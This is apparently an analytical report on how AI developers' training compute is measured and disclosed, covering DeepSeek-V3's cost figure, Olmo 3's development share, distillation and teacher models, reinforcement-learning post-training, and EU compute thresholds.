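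Anthropic filed for its listing on 26 October 2026 and disclosed compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts $2.38 billion for serving customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. This figure is also a remainder, and it is less certain than it looks because Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost among training, research and serving.

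Denain and Wu's method also needs an estimate of each model's training compute. They could make one for MiniMax and Z.ai because those companies publish most of their models. Anthropic does not, so its filing supplies only half of what the calculation needs. This gap matters because Anthropic spends so much on compute and infrastructure, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

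Data centre capacity can be as hard to divide by use as a budget. In a filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX describes training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II site while renting capacity there and at an older site to Anthropic. An estimate of SpaceX's research compute based on the size of its sites would therefore include compute that Anthropic uses.

Research compute also moves between models. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased Astra model after finding early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline. Counting only the compute for Astra-class models would have shown a steep drop in effort, although the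 company was running almost as much reinforcement learning as before.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The best-known dispute over a development cost began with a figure that DeepSeek had labelled quite clearly. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and stated in its technical report that the full training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, almost all of them for pre-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek added that the sum covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

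The figure became famous a month later, when DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 drew worldwide attention. Many readers took $5.6 million to be the whole cost of catching up with American developers, and compared it with those developers' entire budgets. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer of its chips. Other readers thought the figure impossibly low and accused DeepSeek of hiding its real costs.

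DeepSeek disclosed the chip-hours for one model, the price it assumed and a list of what it had left out, and neither reading follows from that. The company did not claim that $5.6 million was its research budget, and it stated the exclusions in the same passage as the number. The assumed price makes little difference. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu use, the total would be between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

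The reporting boundary probably matters much more. If V3's final run had taken the same share of DeepSeek's research compute spending as final runs took at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would have been between $25 million and $58 million. This is only illustrative, because those shares cover all the models a company released in a year, and DeepSeek may have divided its spending quite differently. Still, a reader who wanted to know what DeepSeek spent to develop V3 needed that larger total.

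DeepSeek was less clear about omitting the training of DeepSeek-R1, the teacher model that Casper and colleagues found missing from the figure. R1 supplied some of V3's training data. DeepSeek disclosed this where it described the data but did not mention R1 in its list of excluded costs, so readers had to connect the two passages to see that the total left out R1's training. The charge of understatement is fairer here than for the experiments, which DeepSeek plainly excluded, although the omission does not show how much R1 would have added.

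### A developer that measured its experiments

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), by a team that included researchers from the Allen Institute for AI, estimates the energy use, carbon emissions and water consumption behind the institute's OLMo models, which had up to 13 billion active parameters. It reports early development separately from the final runs, which DeepSeek did not do, and the team believed they were the first to report development's impact for large language models. Development accounted for about half of the total.

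A year later, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) did the same for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and found that development took a much higher share of the chip-hours, 82.2%. The paper counts hyperparameter searches (tests of training settings), failed runs, ablations and trials of different data mixtures as development.

| Stage | All chip-hours | Chip-hours in final runs | Share spent on development |
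|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training (further training on selected data) and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: generating rollouts | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% |
| Reinforcement learning: learning from rollouts | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% |
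| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

Pre-training has the lowest development share because its final runs are so large, but pre-training experiments still account for about 41% of all development hours. Work on mid-training and data mixtures accounts for another 35%. A disclosure limited to the final runs would miss almost all of this data work, since only one in forty of its chip-hours went into the models the institute released.

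Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise in the development share from about 50% to 82% to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. That explains part of the rise, but the share is 68.5% even for pre-training alone, so experiments seem to have grown there too. The earlier models were also smaller, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from how the institute now builds models.

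Whether a run counts as an experiment or a final run can depend on what the developer does with the result. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the institute ran one stage of fine-tuning twice, with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), and merged the results. Each run took about 9,000 chip-hours, and Morrison and colleagues count both as final. If the institute had kept only the better run, the other would presumably have counted as development, even though it used the same amount of compute.

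Morrison and colleagues note that their 82.2% falls within the 77% to 90% that Denain and Wu's shares imply. The agreement is encouraging because the methods are so different, with one study starting from chip-hours for a single family of models and the other from company finances. But the quantities are not quite the same, because Denain and Wu's remainder includes generating synthetic data, whereas the 82.2% leaves out the 4.9 million chip-hours the institute used for that on a different kind of chip. Emissions from electricity use can be added across chips, and by that measure the final runs are about 16% of the total with data generation and 19% without it.

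*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* notes that research uses chips less efficiently than final runs do. This would make the gap between development and final runs smaller in FLOP than in chip-hours, not larger as the paper states, because a chip performs fewer operations per hour at lower utilisation. If Olmo 3's experiments had run at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 18% of chip-hours but about 30% of FLOP.

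The study's power measurements suggest the true difference may have been smaller than that. Development took 82.2% of the chip-hours and 80.9% of the chips' energy, so a chip-hour of development used only about 8% less energy than a chip-hour of a final run. Idle chips draw far less power. During reinforcement learning, the chips training on rollouts were idle about 75% of the time and drew 130 to 220 watts, compared with more than 600 in pre-training. But energy is only a rough guide to FLOP. The chips generating the rollouts also drew about 600 watts, even though generating text usually achieves lower utilisation than pre-training.

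Morrison and colleagues point out that critics can no longer call detailed reporting impossible for a project with many stages. The institute is a non-profit that publishes its methods, so it had less to lose by reporting in detail than a company with rivals would. For developers that won't publish a full table, Morrison and colleagues suggest publishing at least a multiplier, the resources used for development divided by those used for the final runs. For Olmo 3, it would be about 4.6 in chip-hours. Such a multiplier would have prevented much of the confusion over DeepSeek-V3.

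### Experiments run by AI agents

Morrison and colleagues expect development costs to grow further if language models start refining training methods by themselves. This has begun to some extent. OpenAI's researchers now rely heavily on AI agents, which can write code, run it and act on the result with little supervision. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its available compute also grew a lot over that time, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

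A count of training runs would also leave out the compute that the agents use to write code and read results. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, usage had recently been doubling roughly every month. At $600 a day each, 1,000 researchers would use $150 million worth in a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than its prices, but its heaviest users would pull the average well above the median.

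The EU's exclusion of research that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans" is hard to apply to experiments that agents launch. Suppose an agent trains 200 small models to find the best learning rate. If a researcher reads the results and picks a rate, the compute for those models doesn't count. If the agent enters the same rate into the final run's settings itself, the released model is the same, but on a literal reading the compute for all 200 models counts. That reading could also count the compute for any other automatic search.

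Much work will fall between these two cases. A researcher might approve an agent's recommendation after reading one line of its report, and it is hard to say whether that counts as a lesson. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning is a minimal part of what its agents write. If that is typical, the exclusion would still cover most experiments today.

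The Commission may have meant "humans" literally, or as shorthand for research that produces only knowledge, whether a person or an agent then applies it. The literal reading is closer to the text, but it makes a model's total depend on who read the results, which doesn't help a regulator judge what the model can do. The looser reading avoids this problem, but it excludes a growing amount of work that improves models without any person learning from it.

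The choice could decide whether a model crosses the EU's threshold. Take a model whose final run used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the 10^25 that triggers the duties, and suppose that agents ran all its experiments and applied the results themselves. With Olmo 3's ratio of development to final runs, and the same utilisation for both, the literal reading gives

2 × 10^24 × (1 + 4.6) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

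which is above the threshold. If the experiments ran at half the utilisation of the final run, the total would be about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model would stay below it.

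## How much compute generated data and teacher models supply

A count of final training runs omits experiments, and it also omits the compute behind generated data and teacher models. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, and they train large models partly so that smaller ones can learn from them. Much of a new model's ability can come from that earlier compute. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI and its co-writers, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the language model it learned from, while its own training used only 3% as much compute.

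### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a student can learn to match the teacher's soft labels, the probabilities for every possible next token described earlier. To do so, it minimises

loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

where the sum runs over every possible next token a, p(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(a) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

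The teacher can also write text, which the student trains on as it would on human writing. Text carries less information per token than probabilities do, but a developer can get it from another company's model by prompting it. Epoch AI and its co-writers reserve the word "distillation" for matching probabilities and call training on generated text synthetic data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) uses "distillation" for any training on a stronger model's outputs.

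### Three amounts of compute

Both methods use compute to train the teacher, run it, and train the student. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 2 trillion tokens, using about two operations per parameter per token. The developer trains a student with 5 billion parameters on the better half of those tokens.

Training the teacher: 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

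Running the teacher: 2 × 5 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Training the student: 6 × 5 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^22 FLOP

Counting only the student's training gives 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the total. Even if the teacher already existed and its training required no extra compute, the student's training would be only 13% of the remaining compute.

Half of the generation compute in this example produced text that the developer discarded. If the developer had kept one token in ten, the teacher would have had to generate 10 trillion tokens, using 10^24 FLOP, and the figure for the student's own training would not have changed.

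Filtering generated data also takes compute. If a model with 1 billion parameters scores all 2 trillion tokens, it uses 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 2% of the compute for generation. If the teacher scores its own text in a separate pass, it processes every token again, which doubles the 2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025) reports that generating nine attempts at each of 50,000 examples took about 95 GPU-hours and that filtering them added only 4–5%, which is closer to the case of the small scorer. The GPU-hours can only be approximate because the attempts came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs on Google's machines.

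Generating data can also require processing a lot of existing text. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) study models that rewrite documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. They count two operations per parameter for each token the model takes as input and two for each token it generates. They also warn that FLOP are a fair guide to cost only when the chips are busy calculating, and chips generating text are often idle while data arrives from memory.

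### Charging for the teacher

When a student matches probabilities, the teacher processes the same text that the student trains on. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, write the total in a form that makes the accounting choice explicit. In simplified notation,

C ≈ 6 × P_S × D_S + a × 2 × P_T × D_S + b × 6 × P_T × D_T

P_S and P_T are the parameters of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the tokens each trains on. The factors a and b, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the teacher's running and training to charge to the student. (The study itself uses a more exact count than two operations per parameter, because it includes small models with long texts.)

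The table applies the study's four scenarios to the teacher and student above, except that the teacher produces soft labels for 1 trillion tokens instead of generating text.

| What the student is charged for | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 0 | 0 | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Also running a teacher that already exists | 1 | 0 | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Also training the teacher, whose saved probabilities will serve many students | 0 | 1 | 3.03 × 10^24 FLOP |
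| Everything | 1 | 1 | 3.13 × 10^24 FLOP |

The totals differ by a factor of about 100, although the student is the same in every row.

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation is worthwhile. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute. But if a developer has to train the teacher and wants only one student, spending all the compute on training the student directly produces a better model. Distillation therefore appears to need little compute largely because somebody has already trained the teacher, or because the compute used to train it is spread over other uses.

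The study also estimates how a developer should divide its compute if it counts all the teacher's compute toward one student. For students with more than about 10 billion parameters and budgets above 10^25 FLOP, the best division is roughly a third each for training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. This is an extrapolation, because the budgets are far larger than those in the experiments. If it holds, counting only the student's training would still miss about two-thirds of the compute in a project that follows this division.

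### How large the omission is in practice

The compute for generated text depends mostly on how large the teacher is beside the student. Dividing the formula for generation by the formula for training gives

generation ÷ student's training = 1/3 × (P_T ÷ P_S) × (G ÷ D_S)

where G is the number of tokens the teacher generates. If the models are the same size and the student trains once on everything the teacher writes, generation takes a third as much compute as training. A larger teacher or more discarded text raises the ratio, while mixing in human-written text lowers it.

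Epoch AI and its co-authors estimate data generation for phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on an unusually large share of synthetic data, at about 25% of pre-training compute. They call phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The estimate is rough because GPT-4o helped produce the data and OpenAI has not disclosed that model's size. It includes the compute used to run GPT-4o but not to train it.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that generating data took 26.7% of the total compute for a student model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion. Those percentages include the reinforcement learning that taught the generator to write useful text. The breakdown omits the earlier training of the model that became the generator.

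A low percentage can still hide a large contribution. For their largest test, Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter student with a total budget of 10^22 FLOP. Rewrites made up 32% of its training tokens, and they came from SmolLM2, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. With reading and writing both charged, the ratio is

1/3 × (1.7 ÷ 22) × (2 × 0.32) ≈ 1.6%.

This small addition of rewrites closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap to SmolLM2 on a test of text prediction where lower scores are better. A model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens but with no rewrites, averaged 1.061, while the model with rewrites scored 0.983 and SmolLM2 scored 0.972. Much of the improvement was on code, and SmolLM2's training data contained far more code than the student's natural text did. The student seems to have gained from SmolLM2's training, which took about 1.1 × 10^23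 FLOP. Roberts and colleagues leave that compute out of the student's budget, although it is 11 times as large as the budget.

Small models at the other end of the range train entirely on generated text. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes four such models. A leading language model produced examples, and PleIAs fine-tuned two smaller models on them to serve as teachers. These teachers wrote most of the four models' training corpus, which has almost 80 billion tokens and is based on Wikipedia articles. The paper reports that the four models come close, on several tests, to similar models that trained on 80 to 700 times as many tokens.

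That comparison leaves out the compute used to generate the tokens. If a model with 12 billion parameters, the size of one of the two writers, had generated the whole corpus, it would have used about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Training the main PleIAs model, which has 594 million parameters, on roughly 156 billion tokens (about two passes over the corpus) took 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Generation would then have taken more than three times as much compute as training that model. Generation also accounts for most of the GPU-hours reported in the paper, at 10,804 of 16,044, or 67%, not counting any calls to the leading model at the start of the chain.

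So phi-4's 25% no longer looks extreme for a small model. Data generation can also take substantial compute in a project that uses plenty of human-written text. Morrison and colleagues' emissions figures for Olmo 3 imply that generating its synthetic data emitted roughly as much as all its final training runs, though rounding leaves a wide margin of error. The ratio of data-generation compute to training compute is probably lower for the largest models, because few teacher models are much bigger than they are.

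Large developers also distil their own models, and in those cases the teacher's training compute is likely to be the biggest omission. According to Epoch AI and its co-writers, Meta distilled the small and medium versions of Llama 4 from a larger model, Behemoth. For Maverick, the medium version, Meta used codistillation, in which the student learns from a teacher that is still being trained. When the teacher processes a passage for its own training, the same calculation can supply the student's training target. The developer then can't cleanly separate the compute used to run the teacher from the compute used to train it, and counting both in full would count the shared operations twice.

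### Teachers that belong to another company

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. It attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so Claude served as a reward model. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

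These are one company's claims about its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but outsiders cannot inspect those records. Anthropic also uses the claims to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. Readers also cannot tell from the number of exchanges how many ended up in training data.

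Outsiders have little other evidence. Denain and Wu mention a finding that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. They give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written pages on the web.

If MiniMax did train on Claude's answers, the compute behind them would probably appear in neither company's training total. MiniMax's chips did not perform the work, and Anthropic would presumably record it as serving customers. Running Claude may have taken surprisingly little compute, however. Suppose the model had 100 billion active parameters and processed 2,000 tokens in each exchange. The 13 million exchanges would take

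2 × 10^11 × 13 × 10^6 × 2,000 = 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

Anthropic does not publish Claude's size, and coding tasks can involve much longer texts, so this estimate may be low. But even with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, it would be 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5% of the EU's threshold. Leaving out the compute that trained Claude matters more, because without that training the answers would have been of little use.

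A developer that openly buys answers from another company's model would also struggle to report the compute used to generate them. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and generated training data at fixed budgets, and it uses open-weight models because its accounting needs exact token counts. Those counts may not be available for another company's private model, and a FLOP estimate also needs the number of active parameters.

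Erben and colleagues warn against a rule that treats data a company generated differently from data it acquired elsewhere. Under such a rule, if two student models trained on identical text, the one whose developer ran its own teacher model would have the larger compute total. They exclude reusable generated text, which treats both students alike but makes both appear to have needed little compute. Counting the compute used to generate the text for both would often require information from the seller.

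### Sharing out a teacher's training

If every student's total includes the teacher's full training compute, adding up those totals counts the same compute repeatedly, as it does when each total includes the compute for a shared dataset. A separate disclosure for the teacher would add it once more. Including the teacher's compute in full also leaves no clear point at which to stop tracing back through earlier models. The leading model behind the PleIAs corpus, for example, may itself have been trained on other models' outputs.

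Counting all of a teacher model's compute toward its student's total also does not reliably track the student's capability. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well. Beyond that point, more compute for the teacher would raise the student's total while lowering the student's performance.

Counting none of the teacher's training compute avoids these problems, but it greatly understates the compute used to develop the student. The alternative is to divide the teacher's training compute among its uses. For example, the 50-billion-parameter teacher might generate 2 trillion tokens for each of ten students and 80 trillion for customers.

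| Rule for the teacher's training | Charge to each student | Charge to all ten | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge none | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Charge all of it to every student | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | The teacher's training compute |
| Divide it equally among students | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Also how many students there will be |
| Divide it by tokens written for any use | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Also how many tokens the teacher will write for everyone |

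Each student's own data and training would add 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Its total would therefore range from 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP if none of the teacher's compute is counted to 3.23 × 10^24 FLOP if all of it is.

As with discarded branches, each student's share depends on what the developer does later. An equal division would assign the first student the full 3 × 10^24 FLOP at first, but only a tenth of that once there were ten students, so a model could fall below a legal threshold without changing. The developer could instead base the division on a forecast, as accountants do when they spread the cost of a machine over its expected life. An equal division would also let a company lower each figure by training a few trivial extra students. Dividing by tokens is less vulnerable to this, because a student that uses little of the teacher's output is assigned little of the compute.

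However, dividing a teacher model's training compute among its students helps estimate the resources used to develop each student. A student learns just as much from a teacher that has nine other students, so the number of students should not affect a measure of capability. A company that trained the teacher itself also doesn't need to divide the teacher's compute when calculating its total for the year.

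For assessing capability, it is more relevant to know how much compute the student would have needed without a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues' formulas could in principle give an estimate, because they predict how well a model of a given size will perform with distillation and with ordinary training. The predictions were accurate to within about 1%, but only for text prediction and for models much smaller than the leading ones. Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet convert broader gains in capability into an equivalent amount of compute.

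Until someone can, it seems most useful to name the teacher model and give the three amounts separately, along with the number of tokens the teacher processed or generated. In the MiniMax case, Anthropic would have to supply most of this information, and for several models, since it says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of that version's release. Dividing the teachers' training compute by tokens could still mislead. If the exchanges with MiniMax made up a thousandth of everything those models generated, this method would assign MiniMax's student a thousandth of the compute used to train them. But Anthropic says MiniMax asked mainly about coding and using software tools, where Claude was strongest, so the student may have gained much more than that share suggests.

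## How much compute reinforcement learning adds after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data by attempting tasks. Until late 2024, this usually took so little compute compared with pre-training that leaving it out of a total made little difference. At least one developer says its post-training now takes more compute than its pre-training did.

### What one step costs

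A step of reinforcement learning uses compute to generate rollouts, score them and update the parameters. For a language model with P parameters, generating a token takes about 2 × P FLOP, and training on it takes about 6 × P, as in pre-training. Scoring takes almost no compute if a simple program checks the answer. If a reward model with R parameters processes the whole rollout, it adds about 2 × R FLOP per token.

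Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters makes ten attempts at each of a million problems, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. The model writes 10^11 tokens in all.

Generating the attempts: 2 × 10^10 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

Scoring them with a reward model of the same size: 2 × 10^21 FLOP

Updating on every attempt: 6 × 10^21 FLOP

The updates take 60% of the total compute, or 75% if a program does the scoring. But developers don't have to train on every attempt. Some methods train the model by comparing attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem when all ten attempts succeed or all ten fail. If the developer used a program for scoring and trained on only one attempt in ten, the updates would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 23% of the total. A developer that counted only updates would then leave out most of the compute.

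Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided compute among rollouts, updates and scoring for small models trained on maths problems. In the runs that earned the highest rewards, a 3-billion-parameter model used about 72% of its FLOP for updates when simple rules did the scoring, and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter reward model did. These shares seem to result mostly from how the compute was counted. The experiments used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters fixed, and Wilhelm and Kao assume that such an update takes at least 85% as much compute as a full one. With the usual operation counts per parameter, that makes 5.1 operations for learning and 2 for generating, and 5.1 ÷ 7.1 is 72%. The experiments therefore show how much compute a large reward model can add, but not that 72% is the best share for updates. Wilhelm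 and Kao recommend that developers report the compute for each of the three parts separately.

AlphaGo Zero is a far more extreme case. Before each move in a practice game, the program searched through continuations, using its neural network to judge them, and the refined choice of move became a training example. According to figures from Erben and colleagues, searching for a move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it. Training on a position takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes, so the ratio implies that the search ran the network about 1,600 times per move.

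A language model normally runs once for each token it writes, so the ratio of 540 does not apply to it. But the gap would widen again if a developer had the model generate many continuations and trained it on only the best. A reader can therefore judge the omission only if the developer reports how many tokens the model generated and how many it was trained on.

Erben and colleagues would count AlphaGo Zero's search because the positions it produced were useful mainly for training that program in its current state. Language-model rollouts seem to count for the same reason when the model learns from its own latest attempts. However, they say that definitive guidance on reasoning training would require more technical detail than developers have published. California's SB 53 includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether rollouts count, and the European Commission leaves out the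 training of reward models.

For its V4 models in 2026, DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate specialists for different domains, then distilled them into a single model for release. The specialists' reinforcement learning never updated the released model's parameters, so a compute count limited to those updates would omit it. The Commission's exclusion for teacher models would probably leave it out too. The same reinforcement learning would have counted if DeepSeek had run it directly on the released model.

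### How the share has changed

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of training compute. In what they call an educated guess, Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B, a model of that generation, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until around September 2024. Developers then found ways to use much more post-training effectively, which led to reasoning models that write out long chains of steps before they answer.

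The figures since then vary in quality. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the developer's own chip-hours, and the figures for Olmo 3 come from the Allen Institute's detailed records. The table uses figures from Epoch AI and its co-writers for OpenAI's o1 and for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning from V3's base model. The claim about xAI's Grok 4 comes from a secondary source, TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025). The figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 comes from *DeepSeek V4*, a third-party comparison of DeepSeek's models. The two figures for 2026 are claims by Cursor, a coding software company, in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) and *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

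| Model | Date | Size relative to pre-training | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | All post-training, in chip-hours |
| o1 | Late 2024 | Probably under 10% | Reasoning training |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | About 20% | Reinforcement learning |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | Reinforcement learning, in compute spending |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | Over 10% | All post-training, in cost |
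| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | 9% | Reinforcement learning in the final runs, in chip-hours |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% | All post-training |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | About 570% | Additional training and reinforcement learning |

Even the best-known of these figures, the one for R1-Zero, is less certain than it seems. Erben and colleagues cite an outside analyst for a similar claim about the related model R1, but they put post-training at about 20% of total compute. That would be 25% of pre-training compute, whereas a fifth of pre-training compute would be 17% of pre-training and post-training combined.

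The Composer figures are the highest but hard to compare with the rest. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, and says 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The 570% figure assumes the other 15% was Kimi's original training. That 85% also included further pre-training, so the share for reinforcement learning alone must be lower. Cursor does not give a total in FLOP for either model, and it has a commercial reason to stress how much it added. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have published a comparable share for any of their 2026 models, so the table cannot show what is typical of the largest developers.

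Growth rates are a poor guide to how much compute reinforcement learning adds. In 2025, Epoch AI and its co-authors estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If post-training had started at 1% of pre-training in September 2024 and grown tenfold every four months, it would have matched a fixed amount of pre-training by May 2025. Yet in June, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small, especially compared with pre-training. A month later, xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Some developers were evidently scaling reinforcement learning much faster than others.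 Epoch AI did not expect the rapid growth to last much more than a year, because tripling post-training would soon mean nearly tripling the whole training budget.

Small-scale research gives mixed evidence about what share of compute reinforcement learning will eventually take. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew, because more pre-training brought diminishing returns, but the model had only 20 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives the best division for a simplified system, in which the share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, and pre-training gets the largest share. Neither result is a sound basis for predicting how a large developer will divide its compute.

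Reinforcement learning's share of compute also depends on the reporting boundary. It was about 8% of the chip-hours in Olmo 3's final runs, but about 17% with experiments included. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is less developed, so the team had to run each stage several times to find good settings. Testing also used a larger share of the compute during post-training, because reasoning models write long answers. A disclosure limited to the final runs would therefore understate the effort behind reinforcement learning more than the effort behind pre-training.

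### Why the share depends on the unit

During pre-training, a chip can process all the tokens in a passage at once because the text already exists. During a rollout, the model must generate tokens one at a time, and at each step the chip rereads the parameters from memory and does relatively little arithmetic with them. Developers can generate many attempts in parallel to raise utilisation, but it usually remains lower than in pre-training. Reinforcement learning therefore takes a larger share of chip-hours and cost than of FLOP.

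The size of the difference is uncertain because Denain and Wu use one range of utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text and a lower one in their appendix. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning is 17% of the total FLOP. At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, it would account for 31% of the chip-hours with the main text's figures and 59% with the appendix's. The developer could truthfully call reinforcement learning a small addition based on FLOP, or the larger part of the work based on chip-hours and the appendix's figures.

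The conversion also works in reverse. If xAI's equal spending on pre-training and reinforcement learning for Grok 4 meant equal chip-hours, reinforcement learning would have been about 30% of the FLOP using the main text's figures and 12% using the appendix's. Both shares are consistent with the claim of equal spending.

Olmo 3 shows the same effect within reinforcement learning. In its final runs, generating rollouts took 69% of the reinforcement learning chip-hours. If the model was trained once on every token it generated, generation would have used only about a quarter of the combined FLOP for generation and updates. The chips that updated the model were also mostly idle, so chip-hours are a poor guide to the FLOP used for either generation or updates.

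These conversions could matter for a model close to a legal threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and *DeepSeek V4* gives its pre-training data as 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The comparison includes no figure for V4's post-training, only a description of it as similar in scale to V3.2's. If V4's post-training cost 10% as much as pre-training and consisted mostly of reinforcement learning, it would bring the total to about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP with the main text's utilisation range, or 9.8 × 10^24 with the appendix's. An outsider cannot tell from these estimates which side of the threshold the model is on. The short formula alone was about 6% too low for Llama 3.1 405B, and an error of that size would put V4-Pro above the threshold before any post-training.

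### Equal FLOP with unequal effects

Even an exact total would count a FLOP of pre-training and a FLOP of reinforcement learning equally, although they may have very different effects on what a model can do. Epoch AI and its co-authors compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model in its high-effort setting. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. They think the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

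OpenAI has not confirmed the assumptions behind this comparison. Epoch AI and its co-writers acknowledge that o1-high may not have used GPT-4o as its base and that their compute figures are best guesses. If o1-high started from a better base model, reasoning training accounts for less of the gain. The model also reasons for longer when it answers, and training totals don't include that compute. Some of the gain therefore comes from this longer reasoning, although training taught the model to make use of it.

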